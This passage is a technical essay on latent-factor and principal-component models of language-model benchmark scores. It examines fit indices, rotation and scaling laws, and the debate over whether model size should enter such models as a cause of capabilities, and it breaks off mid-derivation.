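# Model size in latent-factor models of language-model capabilities: measurement assumptions and causal claims

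## Benchmark scores, latent factors and scaling laws

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that generates text by predicting which word is likely to come next. Researchers compare LLMs by running them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers, users and regulators care about a mathematics benchmark score mainly as evidence of whether the LLM can do mathematics. Latent-factor models are one statistical way to estimate such capabilities from benchmark scores. Psychologists developed these models to estimate a few unobserved abilities from how people's scores on many tests rise and fall together. In the past few years, several research groups have fitted them to LLM scores.

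An LLM's size is its number of parameters, the numerical weights that training adjusts. Human test-takers have no counterpart to it. LLMs range from under a billion parameters to hundreds of billions or more, and larger ones tend to score higher on most benchmarks. Most factor models of benchmark scores leave size out. The dispute over whether to include it, and at what point, is as much about statistics as about LLMs.

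### The table of scores

Latent-factor analysis starts with a table that has one row per LLM and one column per test. *Data*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, calls this table a response matrix and uses single questions as columns. Its matrix for MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice knowledge test, has 48 rows and 12,257 columns, and each entry records whether an answer was right or wrong. Factor analysts often average over questions first, so each column holds the accuracy on a whole benchmark or one of its subtasks. These observed scores are called indicators. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis that argues for treating size as a cause of capabilities, Kearns (2025) built a table of 4,395 LLMs and 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles in logic, language and common sense.

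The columns of these tables correlate positively. In Kearns's data, the average rank correlation between two subtasks is 0.64. The highest, 0.93, is between two subtasks that involve recalling attributes from a structured list, and the lowest, 0.11, is between a sports subtask and a puzzle called Web of lies. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports positive correlations for all 15 pairs among six benchmarks, though the correlation between HumanEval (programming) and MMLU-Pro was only 0.04. Psychologists call this all-positive pattern a positive manifold. Charles Spearman found it in schoolchildren's grades in 1904 and attributed it to a single general factor, which he named general intelligence, or g.

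### The factor model

For any one LLM, the factor model is

y = Λf + ε

Here y is the list of the LLM's scores on the p indicators, each rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 across all the LLMs in the table. The list f gives the LLM's standing on m latent capabilities, called factors, with m smaller than p. Λ (capital lambda) is a grid of p rows and m columns. Each number in it, called a loading, measures how strongly one indicator depends on one factor. The last term, ε, contains one error per indicator for whatever the factors do not explain. The word "error" is slightly misleading because ε includes any real skill that only one of the benchmarks requires, as well as the effects of wrong answer keys and awkward prompt formats.

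Nobody observes f, and nobody knows Λ in advance. Researchers can compute the correlations among the indicators, though, and the model restricts what those can be. The covariance matrix that it implies is

Σ = ΛΦΛᵀ + Θ

where Φ holds the variances and covariances of the factors, Θ those of the error terms, and Λᵀ is Λ with rows and columns swapped. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, use the same equation, with another letter for Θ, on more than 4,000 LLMs from the public Open LLM Leaderboard. Two assumptions carry the weight: the error terms do not correlate with the factors, and they do not correlate with each other, so that Θ has zeros everywhere off its diagonal. Shalizi (2016), in *Factor Models*, points out that rescaling the variables costs nothing, while these assumptions about absent correlations are the substance of the model and could be wrong.

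Suppose two standardized indicators load on a single factor f at 0.8 and 0.5, so that their scores are 0.8f + ε₁ and 0.5f + ε₂. Their correlation is the average product of the two scores. Expanding the product gives one term in f², which averages 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 because f has variance 1, and three terms containing an error, which all average zero. The implied correlation is therefore 0.40. The factor accounts for 0.8² = 64% of the variance in the first indicator and 0.5² = 25% in the second, and error accounts for the rest.

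With four or more indicators, data can contradict the one-factor model. If two more indicators have loadings of 0.6 and 0.7, the correlation between indicators 1 and 2 is still 0.40, and the model implies correlations of 0.42 between 3 and 4, 0.56 between 1 and 4, and 0.30 between 2 and 3. The products 0.40 × 0.42 and 0.56 × 0.30 both equal 0.168. If one factor is enough, this kind of equality, called a tetrad equation, must hold for every set of four indicators. Spearman found that it roughly held for his school grades and concluded that general intelligence must exist. Shalizi calls this inference fallacious because models without any such factor can imply the same equations. The equations later failed in larger batteries of mental tests, and psychologists moved to models with several factors.

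The model depends on local independence, which means that indicators correlate only through the factors. Among LLMs with the same value of f, the two scores in the example vary only because of ε₁ and ε₂, which are uncorrelated. For right-or-wrong answers, Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models* defines local independence to mean that, given the LLM's ability, the probability of its whole pattern of answers is the product of the probabilities of the separate answers. Questions that share a reading passage or a prompt template can break this condition. The usual check is to look for correlations among the residuals, the parts of the scores left over after fitting. If ε₁ and ε₂ had a covariance of 0.10, the two indicators would correlate at 0.50, and a researcher who assumed that Θ was diagonal would get loadings that are too high, because the loadings would have to account for the extra 0.10. Hardy and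 colleagues tried six different factor structures on the leaderboard and found leftover dependence among the questions under every one.

### Exploratory and confirmatory analysis, and rotation

In an exploratory factor analysis, the researcher estimates every loading freely and uses the data to choose how many factors to keep. A common aid is parallel analysis, which keeps only the factors that explain more variance than the corresponding factors from random tables of the same size. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports such an analysis of 156 LLMs on ten benchmarks. It indicated a single factor that accounted for 75% of the total variance, with every loading above 0.76. The same procedure indicated five factors for Kearns's 19 subtasks, so the number of factors depends a good deal on which indicators and LLMs are included.

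A confirmatory analysis starts from a hypothesis about which indicators depend on which factors. The researcher sets the other loadings to zero and checks whether the remaining ones can reproduce the correlations. Hardy and colleagues compared several structures, including one factor per benchmark, a single factor for all benchmarks, and a bifactor structure, in which each question loads on a general factor and on a factor specific to its own benchmark.

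Exploratory analysis has an awkward feature known as the rotation problem. When there are two or more factors, the correlations do not determine the loadings. Here are two solutions for the same four indicators, both with uncorrelated factors:

| Indicator | Solution A, factor 1 | Solution A, factor 2 | Solution B, factor 1 | Solution B, factor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
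| 2 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.78 | −0.35 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.78 | −0.35 |
| Share of common variance | 50% | 50% | 83% | 17% |

Apart from rounding, solutions A and B both imply a correlation of 0.73 within each pair of similar indicators (1 with 2, 3 with 4) and 0.48 across the pairs, so no amount of this kind of data could favour one over the other. Yet a reader would report two capabilities of equal weight from solution A, but a dominant general factor and a minor contrast from solution B. Solution B is solution A with the axes rotated by 45 degrees. Shalizi shows that any rotation of the factors, with a compensating rotation of the loadings, leaves the fit unchanged. If the factors may correlate, even more solutions fit equally well.

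Researchers choose a rotation by convention or by assumption. Varimax, a popular convention, makes the squared loadings on each factor as uneven as possible, so that most are either large or close to zero. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2025) instead specifies anchor benchmarks in advance, each of which may load on only one capability. This moves the analysis toward confirmatory factor analysis. Either way, the largest factor's share of the variance depends on both the data and the rotation. If a dominant factor appears in one analysis but not in another, a change of rotation is one of the first explanations to rule out.

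### Principal components

Many studies of benchmark scores use principal component analysis (PCA) instead of a factor model, and the results look similar. A principal component is a weighted sum of the observed scores. The weights of the first component maximize its variance, and those of each later component do the same while keeping it uncorrelated with the earlier ones. PCA has no error term. Kearns describes it as the factor model with ε set to zero and an additional condition on the weights, so that all the variance in the scores counts as common variance.

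The two indicators from before, which loaded at 0.8 and 0.5 and correlated at 0.40, illustrate the difference. For two standardised variables, the leading component weights both equally and has a variance of 1 + 0.40 = 1.40 out of a total of 2, or 70%. The factor that produced the correlation accounts for only (0.64 + 0.25)/2, or about 45%. The surplus is error included in the component, and the equal weights don't reflect that one indicator measures the factor much better than the other. The gap shrinks with many indicators and high loadings, but the 90% that *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* gives for the leading component of five benchmarks, across 19 LLMs, is still not on the same scale as the 75% from the factor analysis of 156 LLMs.

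Shalizi also distinguishes factor models from PCA by their purpose. A factor model is a hypothesis about how the scores were generated and can fail on new data, whereas PCA is an algebraic summary that can be computed for any table, with no hypothesis to test.

### Measuring fit

A large share of explained variance does not show that a factor model fits. Shalizi cites simulations by Peterson (2000) in which a few factors explained 40% or 50% of the variance in data that did not come from a factor model. The usual fit indices are based on the difference between the observed correlations and those the fitted model implies.

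Chi-square (χ²) is the basic measure of that gap. In the standard version, it is twice the difference in log-likelihood between the factor model and an unrestricted model that reproduces every correlation exactly. If the factor model is right, χ² should be close to its degrees of freedom, which is the number of distinct correlations minus the number of freely estimated loadings. With seven indicators and one factor, there are 21 correlations and 7 loadings, which leaves 14 degrees of freedom. A χ² far above 14 is evidence against the model. But for a given amount of misfit, χ² grows with the number of LLMs, so with several thousand of them even a trivial discrepancy leads to rejection.

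RMSEA, the root mean square error of approximation, corrects for this. With n LLMs and df degrees of freedom,

RMSEA = √[(χ² − df) / (df × (n − 1))]

or zero if χ² is below df. A χ² of 300 on 100 degrees of freedom gives 0.07 with 401 LLMs and 0.02 with 4,001. Lower is better. Kearns, following conventions in social science, treats values up to 0.10 as acceptable and up to 0.06 as excellent. Two companions often appear beside it: SRMR, roughly the average gap between observed and implied correlations, and CFI, which compares the model with a baseline in which no indicators correlate and is best at 1.

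These indices can favor flexible models too strongly. In the comparison by Hardy and colleagues, RMSEA, where lower is better, was 0.09 for separate, uncorrelated benchmark factors, 0.06 for a single factor, 0.05 for the bifactor structure, and 0.04 for a bifactor structure whose benchmark factors could also correlate. On held-out observations, however, the plain bifactor structure did better than the more flexible one, with an AUC of 0.95 compared with 0.77. AUC is the chance of ranking a random correct answer above a random wrong one.

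AIC and BIC, the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria, put an explicit price on flexibility:

AIC = 2d − 2 ln ℓ

BIC = d ln n − 2 ln ℓ

where d is the number of parameters in the statistical model and ℓ is the highest likelihood it can reach. Lower is better again. An extra parameter adds 2 to AIC and, with 4,395 LLMs, about 8.4 to BIC, so it has to raise the log-likelihood by more than 1 or more than 4.2 to pay for itself. The absolute values mean nothing, and a difference between two models is meaningful only if both describe the same data. Kearns, who fitted models to raw accuracies and to a transformed version of them, compared AIC and BIC only within each version for this reason.

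### Scaling laws

Engineers had been predicting LLM performance for years without any latent variables. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates performance to the resources that went into an LLM. Cai and colleagues give the common form, which they credit to Hoffmann and colleagues (2022):

L = E + A/s^α + B/t^β

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the LLM predicts text it has not seen, s is the number of parameters, and t is the number of training tokens (the words and word fragments in the training data). E is the loss that would remain however large s and t became. Researchers estimate E, A, B, α and β from the losses of LLMs they have already trained. Multiplying s by a given factor always shrinks the term A/s^α by the same proportion, which is a good reason to work with the logarithm of size. Doubling s, for example, shrinks the term by about 19% if α is 0.3. Training takes roughly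 6st arithmetic operations, so an LLM with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens needs about 8.4 × 10²² operations. Two LLMs of the same size can therefore differ greatly in training data, compute and loss.

Benchmark accuracy, unlike loss, is bounded between 0 and 1, so researchers usually relate it to log size with an S-shaped logistic curve. Kearns fitted one to each of the 19 subtasks. Size alone explained between 12% of the variance (Web of lies) and 52% (Ruin names, a wordplay task). Hardy and colleagues link about 40% of the variance in leaderboard scores to size. The correlations from which factor analysts infer capabilities are also related to size. When Kearns subtracted the fitted curves and correlated the residuals, the average correlation between subtasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

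Part of the variation that the indicators share is associated with model size, but much of it is not. If a factor model contains only indicators, factors and error terms, the fitting procedure will assign the size-related part to the factors or the errors. Since size predicts scores so well, this raises the question of where it belongs in a factor model.

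## The view that scores depend only on capabilities and error

One answer is to leave size out of the factor model, as most studies of benchmark scores do. A good mathematical argument and a practical one support this practice.

### What the assumption says

Kearns, who rejects the view, calls it "pure measurement". In a pure measurement model, only the latent capabilities f and the error terms ε influence the scores y, so y = Λf + ε. In *From Benchmarks to Skills* (first circulated as *IQ Test for LLMs*), Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) add the usual conditions that the errors are uncorrelated with the capabilities and with each other.

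The claim worth defending is that, apart from error, other factors affect the scores only through the capabilities. Size could still influence a score indirectly, by raising a capability that raises the score, but among LLMs with the same capabilities, the larger ones would have no systematic advantage on any indicator. Someone who fits a pure measurement model might instead mean that nothing but capabilities and error affects the scores even indirectly, which is hard to believe of LLMs, given how well size predicts their scores.

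"Pure measurement model" also has a narrower meaning in causal discovery, the field that tries to infer causes from patterns of correlation. Silva and colleagues (2006) reserve the term for models in which each indicator depends directly on only one latent variable. Most factor models of benchmark scores would not qualify, because exploratory analysis lets every indicator load on every factor. Kearns's use restricts only the kinds of variable in the model, so an indicator may depend on as many capabilities as the data suggest.

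### Two early studies

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) was the first study of this kind on LLMs. The researchers took scores from HELM, a public collection of tests, for 29 LLMs with 0.41 billion to 530 billion parameters. They dropped tasks that had missing scores, lacked a clear cognitive basis or nearly duplicated another task, which left 27. One of the researchers, a cognitive scientist, labelled each task with the ability it mainly seemed to require. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. Three factors gave the best balance between fit and simplicity, and the researchers chose a rotation that allows factors to correlate.

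The three factors accounted for 82% of the variance. Summarising news articles and answering questions about a passage loaded mainly on the largest factor, which Burnell and colleagues named comprehension. Predicting the next word in collections of text loaded on a language-modelling factor, and mathematics and pattern problems loaded on a reasoning factor. Burnell and colleagues concluded that LLM capabilities are "not monolithic" and suggested that a few tasks for each factor could replace much larger benchmarks.

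The fit was poor, with an RMSEA of 0.26 and a CFI of 0.70, when the usual minimum for CFI is 0.90. Burnell and colleagues blamed the small sample, which is reasonable, since they had only 29 LLMs from which to estimate 351 correlations among 27 tasks. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation between comprehension and reasoning was 0.19 to 0.73. They repeated the analysis with a Bayesian method that works better with small samples and assigns each task to at most one factor, which is close to purity in Silva's sense. It produced nearly the same three groups, though it left a law-school admission test unassigned. The grouping therefore does not depend on one method of estimation, but it could still depend on the 29 LLMs, several of which were sizes or versions of the same product.

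They used model size only after extracting the factors, when they correlated the LLMs' scores on each factor with the logarithm of model size. All three correlations were positive.

The next study had far more LLMs and a definite hypothesis. For *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023, published version 2024), Ilić and Gignac downloaded scores for 3,862 LLMs from the Hugging Face repository in March 2024. Many were slight variations on one another. They removed near-duplicates, entries that had since disappeared, and LLMs with very similar names and the same size, which left 591. Two less strict selections, of 1,599 and 2,415 LLMs, gave very similar results.

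Ilić and Gignac assembled 12 tests and assigned three to each of four abilities from a standard theory of human intelligence: fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, domain knowledge, and reading and writing. They planned a confirmatory model with a factor for each ability and a general factor above all four. The model failed because it produced negative residual variances, which are impossible, for two of the four ability factors.

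They then used the data to choose a model. Parallel analysis suggested one factor, but a one-factor model did not fit well enough. A two-factor model was also unsatisfactory, and its factors correlated at 0.78. They settled on a bifactor model, with a general factor for all 12 tests and a second, smaller factor for the knowledge and reading tests. They also allowed the error terms of three pairs of tests to correlate. This model had a CFI of 0.984 and an RMSEA of 0.089. The general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance, with an average loading of 0.81.

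This is good evidence that a strong general factor can describe those 12 tests. It is weaker evidence for the particular model, because Ilić and Gignac chose it after others failed and added one of its three error correlations based on modification indices, which estimate how much each added parameter would improve the fit. The error correlations also relax the strict form of the assumption. In two of the three pairs, the tests correlated at 0.95 or more, so overlapping content probably explains their correlated errors, but any omitted common cause would have a similar effect.

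Ilić and Gignac called the factor "artificial general ability" and avoided "intelligence", partly because the scores might reflect what LLMs had already learned rather than an ability to solve new problems. The tests correlated at 0.73 on average, compared with roughly 0.45 to 0.50 for human tests. Ilić and Gignac suggested that the correlation was higher because LLM scores are more reliable, the tests are longer, and the battery was narrower than a good human one. They did not mention the wide range of model sizes in the sample as an explanation, although they did go on to relate size to the factor scores. As they had predicted, the relationship was positive, with diminishing returns.

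In both of these early studies, the researchers estimated capabilities without using model size and then asked how the capabilities varied with it, so they did not treat size as irrelevant.

### Eight factors, or one

Maimon and colleagues built their own table of scores by running 60 LLMs from 24 model families on 44 tasks. They averaged each score over three versions of the prompt and used another LLM to grade the tasks that required free-form writing. They then applied principal axis factoring, which fits the correlations between tasks and sets aside the variance unique to each one. They kept eight factors, based on two rules of thumb. Each factor should explain more variance than a single standardized task does, and the factors together should explain 85% of the total variance. The eight factors included general language understanding, long-document comprehension, specialized factual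 knowledge and graduate-level reasoning.

They judged the solution mainly by its stability, which they measured as the angle between factor spaces (0° means that two spaces coincide). Randomly removing 30% of the LLMs rotated the space by less than 14°, and removing any one task rotated it by at most 2.4°. Keeping six or seven factors instead of eight rotated it by 43° to 60°, as distinct factors merged or vanished. The first two results support the solution, but the third is less informative because a solution with fewer factors has to lose something.

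Maimon and colleagues also ran a more demanding check, testing whether the factors could predict scores. They held out each of 20 LLMs in turn and used its scores on 12 tasks to reconstruct its scores on all 44. The mean squared error averaged 0.095 on normalised scores. Only one LLM, bloomz-1b7, exceeded their threshold for a poor reconstruction, which they attributed to its different scale and training. When they fitted the factors to 48 earlier LLMs and applied them to newer ones, the error was 0.10 for the earlier group and between 0.32 and 0.42 for the newer ones. A pure measurement model can therefore be useful for predicting scores without any information about size, but it is less useful for LLMs newer than those it was fitted to.

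In one comparison, the factors did worse than a simpler summary. Across 13 LLMs, the average of the eight factor scores had a rank correlation of 0.73 with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two LLMs. A plain average of the task scores reached about 0.86. Maimon and colleagues argue that the plain average's advantage comes from a handful of tasks, and that a profile of eight skills contains information that any single number loses. They did not relate the factors to size in the main analysis.

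*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, by contrast, concludes that LLMs have a general capability and that many popular benchmarks measure the same thing. It bases this on a 2026 factor analysis of 156 LLMs, in which a single factor explained 75% of the variance. The data came from the independent tester Artificial Analysis, and the analysis included only benchmarks with scores for more than 100 LLMs. The main text does not examine how the factor relates to model size either.

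That conclusion applies to the ten benchmarks in the analysis. The same work introduced three tests adapted from neuropsychology and gave them to ten LLMs. The average over the new tests correlated at 0.86 with the average of standard benchmarks, but one of the new tests, an image-based reasoning puzzle, correlated with the standard average at only 0.09. An analysis of a broader set of tests could easily have needed another factor.

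Depending on the study, then, LLMs have one capability, three, eight, or a general capability and a smaller one. Some of this variation is to be expected, because the studies used different tasks, rotations and rules for choosing the number of factors. Ten widely used benchmarks of difficult problems, for example, are less varied than 44 tasks that include sentiment classification, summarisation and questions about contracts. The disagreement is a reason not to treat any particular list of capabilities as settled, but it is not evidence against leaving size out, because a correct pure measurement model could have any of these numbers of factors.

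### An upstream cause leaves the covariances unchanged

The best argument for the view is a short derivation. Let x be the logarithm of model size, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, and suppose that it affects the capabilities:

f = γx + ζ

Here γ (gamma) holds the effect of size on each capability. The disturbance ζ (zeta) is everything else that makes LLMs differ in their capabilities, and it is uncorrelated with x and with the errors. Substituting this into y = Λf + ε gives

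y = Λ(γx + ζ) + ε

If Ψ is the covariance matrix of the disturbances, the covariance matrix of the scores is

Σ = Λ(γγᵀ + Ψ)Λᵀ + Θ

The part in brackets is the covariance matrix of the capabilities, which is Φ in the pure measurement model. The formula is therefore Σ = ΛΦΛᵀ + Θ, the same as without size. Φ includes the effect of size, but the scores alone are not enough to determine how much of Φ comes from size and how much from the disturbances.

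The earlier pair of indicators has loadings of 0.8 and 0.5 on one capability. If γ is 0.6 and the disturbance has a variance of 0.64, the capability has a variance of 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, and the indicators correlate at 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. If size has no effect (γ = 0) and the disturbance has a variance of 1, they also correlate at 0.40, so a researcher who omits size gets the right loadings in both cases.

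Size can also make two capabilities correlate. If γ is 0.6 for each and their disturbances are unrelated, the capabilities correlate at 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. A rotation that allows correlated factors, like the one Burnell and colleagues used, can represent this correlation directly. If a researcher requires uncorrelated factors, the shared part has to go into the loadings instead. The fit is the same, as with any rotation, but one factor may look more general than either capability is.

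The argument would still hold if capabilities rose steeply with size and then leveled off, or if they also depended on training data and fine-tuning. Whatever their causes, the capabilities have some covariance matrix, which Φ represents. Leaving size out of the model leaves those causes unspecified, so size may still have an effect. Similarly, a reading test can be valid for children of several ages without including age in its scoring.

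Leaving size out has an advantage when the purpose is to score LLMs. If a researcher added size to the example with γ = 0.6 and used it to estimate the capability, two LLMs with identical scores on both indicators would get different estimates if their sizes differed. A difference of one standard deviation in log size would separate them by about a quarter of a standard deviation in estimated capability, although more indicators would shrink this gap. Using size this way may well improve predictions, but on a leaderboard it would give an LLM credit for being large.

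### Where the argument stops

The derivation fails if size has direct effects, that is, if it changes some scores without changing the capabilities in the model. The equation for the scores then needs another term:

y = Λf + κx + ε

where κ (kappa) holds the direct effect on each indicator. Leaving size out is now a misspecification, because κx has to end up in the loadings, in the errors, or in an extra factor.

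Suppose size has a direct effect of 0.2 on both indicators in the example, with error variances adjusted to keep each score's variance at 1. The correlation between the indicators rises from 0.40 to about 0.60. Since size and the capability correlate at 0.6, part of the direct effect looks like an effect of the capability. The apparent loadings are 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.92 and 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.62. Their product accounts for 0.57 of the correlation, and only the remaining 0.03 appears as correlated errors.

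Good fit is therefore weaker evidence for this view than it seems. In the example, the loadings absorb most of the direct effect of size, and scores alone would not reveal it. If size directly affects only one indicator, the covariances still have exactly the pure measurement form, but that indicator's loading is wrong. If size directly affects many indicators, an exploratory analysis may extract an additional factor that is partly size. Telling which of these has happened requires data on size.

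This defence is a complete answer to the objection that the model must include size because size affects capabilities. But it depends on the assumption that size affects scores *only* through capabilities. The defence is no reason to believe that assumption, and none of the four studies tested it.

### When sizes are not public

The practical defence is that researchers often do not know an LLM's size. Maimon and colleagues list the open LLMs in their table at 2 billion to 27 billion parameters, and describe the sizes of the proprietary ones as "largely undisclosed". Researchers using a factor model that requires size would have to drop LLMs of undisclosed size, treat their sizes as missing, or use estimates.

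*The LALA Benchmark* (Foster, McGillivray and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this choice can matter. Linguists, philosophers and literary scholars wrote 236 open-ended questions for the benchmark, and human experts graded the answers of 17 LLMs from 0 to 2. Fourteen of the LLMs had open weights and known sizes, from about 3 billion to 671 billion parameters. The developers of the other three, Claude Fable 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.6 Sol, have not published the models' sizes.

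Across all 17 LLMs, with estimated sizes for the three proprietary ones, size correlated with the average score at 0.56 (p = 0.019). Among the 14 LLMs with disclosed sizes, no correlation between size and answer quality was significant at the 0.05 level. Foster and colleagues note that the pattern across all 17 depends on including the proprietary LLMs and on the sizes assigned to them.

Size may still make a difference among the 14. With so few LLMs, a correlation has to exceed about 0.53 to be significant at that level, so a fairly strong relationship could go undetected. Two of the 14 were also base LLMs, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions. Both scored under 3% on the questions used for the main comparison, and one of them, with 671 billion parameters, was among the largest LLMs in the study. Such a low score from so large an LLM would by itself weaken a correlation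 with size.

Dropping the proprietary LLMs also cuts off the upper end of the capability range, since they took the top three places in the human grading. Estimating their sizes keeps them in the analysis, but the estimates may be wrong. If people estimate an LLM's size partly from its performance, the estimates build in a correlation between size and performance.

A pure measurement model avoids all this because it needs only scores, which is an advantage for tables that mix open and proprietary LLMs. This is a much weaker reason to leave size out of the analyses that started the dispute, because Burnell and colleagues list a size for all 29 of their LLMs, and Ilić and Gignac had sizes for 579 of their 591.

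## The view that model size should enter as a cause of capabilities

Kearns argues that leaving size out distorts the estimated capabilities even when every size is public. His concern is construct validity, which is whether a test measures the attribute it is supposed to measure. Psychologists look for two signs of it. Tests of the same attribute should correlate (convergent validity), and they should correlate more with each other than with tests of other attributes (discriminant validity). Two mathematics benchmarks that correlate at 0.7 are poor evidence of a mathematical capability if both also correlate at 0.7 with a geography quiz. The correlations may only show that some LLMs do better on benchmarks in general.

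Model size is a problem mainly for discriminant validity, because it raises scores on nearly every benchmark and so raises the correlations between benchmarks that have little else in common. Maximum likelihood estimation finds the loadings that best reproduce the observed correlations. Because size affects scores so strongly, Kearns expects that in a factor model without size, one factor will act as a proxy for it, loading on every indicator and following log size. He suspected this of the comprehension factor of Burnell and colleagues, which correlated with log size at 0.70, and of the general factor of Ilić and Gignac.

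Even if model size strongly influences capabilities, its influence may not be confined to a single factor. Every rotation of the factors has the same likelihood, so maximum likelihood alone cannot determine whether that influence falls on one factor or is spread over several.

Kearns makes a similar criticism of the engineers' approach. Ruan and colleagues (2024) took seven benchmark scores for 77 LLMs, reduced them to three principal components, and used these "capabilities" in place of size to predict performance on harder tasks. PCA extracts the components before size enters the analysis, so Kearns expected the largest component to be another proxy for size. His own model combines the dependence on size from scaling laws with the error terms from factor analysis. PCA has no such error terms.

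### Age as the human counterpart of size

Kearns thinks that pure measurement models tend to suit people because people have no scaling laws. But in groups of children of different ages, age comes close to playing the role of model size, even though nobody designs a test-taker with a chosen number of parameters. *Complex cognition and individual variability* reports that among 46 children with a mean age of about eight, age alone explained 55% of the variance in raw vocabulary scores and 51% in raw scores on Raven's matrices, a test of reasoning about patterns. Model size explained at most 52% of the variance on any of Kearns's 19 subtasks. Age matters less for some tests. Among the Chinese adolescents in *Establishment of local norms and standardization of the MATRICS consensus cognitive battery*, it added about 33% to the explained variance on a symbol-coding test but only 5% on a test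 of spatial memory.

Psychologists usually remove the effect of age from test scores. *Bayesian Gaussian distributional regression models for more efficient norm estimation* explains that intelligence test norms convert a raw score into a standing relative to a reference population, typically people of the same age in the same country. Many researchers also correct for age before they fit a factor model. For example, *Generalist genes and cognitive abilities in Chinese twins* regressed children's raw scores on age and analyzed only the residuals.

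In *The Factor Structure of Cognitive Functioning in Cognitively Healthy Participants*, Agelink van Rentergem, de Vent and colleagues (2020) make the same argument about age that Kearns makes about model size. In a sample with a wide age range, young adults tend to score well on everything and elderly people badly. Without a correction for age, a factor analysis can then support a single "cognitive" factor that mainly separates the young from the old. To avoid this, the researchers removed the influence of age, sex and education from each study's correlations before combining the studies.

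The correction dates back to the start of factor analysis. In the 1904 work that introduced general intelligence, Spearman discussed age under the heading of "irrelevancies". For one of his measures, he subtracted each boy's rank in school examinations from his rank in age. A boy who ranked 20th in the examinations and 22nd in age therefore placed just above one who ranked 15th and 16th. Spearman treated the uncorrected school order as a measure of present efficiency and the corrected order, provisionally, as a measure of native capacity.

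So the contrast with humans does not hold as Kearns states it, but the comparison helps his case. Factor models of human abilities can leave out age partly because researchers have adjusted the scores for it or tested people of similar ages. A set of LLMs ranging from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters is more like a school where pupils of all ages take the same test.

The variation that goes with age is still real, since a ten-year-old knows more words than a six-year-old. The tests in *Inhibitory Control in Children 4–10 Years of Age* come with both uncorrected scores, which rose with age on every task, and age-corrected scores, because the two serve different purposes. Teachers and clinicians often want to compare a child with others of the same age, whereas someone choosing an LLM usually wants the one that does the job best, whatever its size.

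Researchers can also choose where age enters a model. In the factor model of *Developmental Differentiation and Binding of Mental Processes with g through the Life-Span*, each ability depends on g and, separately, on age, so age can affect an ability without affecting g. In Kearns's model, size affects all the capabilities, and it affects the scores only through them.

### From a scaling law to a linear model

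The structured capabilities model, as Kearns calls it, starts from a scaling law for benchmark scores. By his account, Owen (2024) found that a logistic curve gave the most accurate predictions of benchmark performance from scale. In its basic form the law is

b = σ(u + v log C), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

where b is accuracy on a benchmark, C is the number of arithmetic operations in training, and u and v are constants that the researcher estimates from the data. The function σ climbs from 0 to 1 and is steepest in the middle. Kearns uses the number of parameters, n, in place of C. This makes the law cruder, because it ignores the amount of training data.

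On a multiple-choice test the curve is wrong at the low end. It falls toward zero for the smallest LLMs, but an LLM that guesses among four options will get about 25% right. Owen handled this by subtracting the chance level from the scores and fitting a logistic curve with an offset. Kearns instead borrows a curve from item response theory, the branch of test theory that relates the probability of a right answer to the test-taker's ability, θ:

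b = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp[−α(θ − β)])

The floor c is the chance level, or one divided by the number of options. The difficulty β is the ability at which accuracy is halfway between chance and 100%, and α determines how steeply the curve rises there.

Test theorists wrote this formula for a single question. Kearns applies it to a whole subtask by assuming that all its questions are equally difficult, so the expected accuracy equals the probability of getting any one of them right. Replacing θ with log n gives a scaling law with a floor, the curve he fitted to each of the 19 subtasks. For the structured capabilities model, he replaces θ with a weighted sum of the capabilities, plus error.

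A standard factor model needs a linear relationship. Kearns used lavaan, a package for the programming language R, which cannot fit this curve directly, so he applied the inverse of the curve to the scores:

b′ = β + (1/α) log[(b − c) / (1 − b)]

The ratio compares how far accuracy is above chance with how far it is below 100%. Its logarithm, a logit corrected for guessing, turns the S-shaped curve into a straight line. The constants α and β only stretch and shift each subtask's transformed scores, so they don't affect the correlations between subtasks.

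### Scores at or below chance

The transformation is undefined for perfect scores and for scores at or below chance, where the formula takes the logarithm of zero or a negative number. Scores at or below chance are unlikely to be rare in these data, because eight of the 19 subtasks have only two options per question, and an LLM that guesses on 250 such questions has a slightly better than even chance of getting 125 or fewer right. Kearns does not explain what he did with these scores.

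He does not seem to have dropped the LLMs with undefined scores. For a statistical model with d parameters fitted to N LLMs, BIC exceeds AIC by d(log N − 2). His factor model of the transformed scores without size has 104 free parameters: 95 loadings, 19 error variances and 10 factor covariances, minus 20 that are redundant because the factors can be rotated. He reports a gap of 665 between BIC and AIC, which matches the full sample of 4,395 LLMs and would allow him to have dropped only about 15. He must therefore have replaced the undefined scores with finite values, or treated them as missing while keeping the same LLMs' other scores.

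A replacement value could affect the results, because the transformation magnifies differences near chance. On a two-option subtask with 250 questions, going from 126 right answers to 130 changes the transformed score as much as going from 150 to about 195. A difference of four answers could easily be luck, since the number of right answers from guessing has a standard deviation of about eight. An LLM with 125 right answers should score below one with 126, but the formula does not determine how far below. A very low replacement value would turn guessing LLMs into outliers, which can strongly affect correlations.

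The chance level is doubtful for some subtasks. Kearns lists six options for Ruin names and seven for Logical deduction, but his sample questions from them have four and three options. If he used one in seven as the chance level for all of Logical deduction, an LLM that was only guessing would often appear to have some skill. That would leave fewer scores undefined but distort the scale for the weakest LLMs.

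### The missing disturbance

The final step is to make the capabilities depend on size. Kearns writes the result as

B = L[w log n] + E

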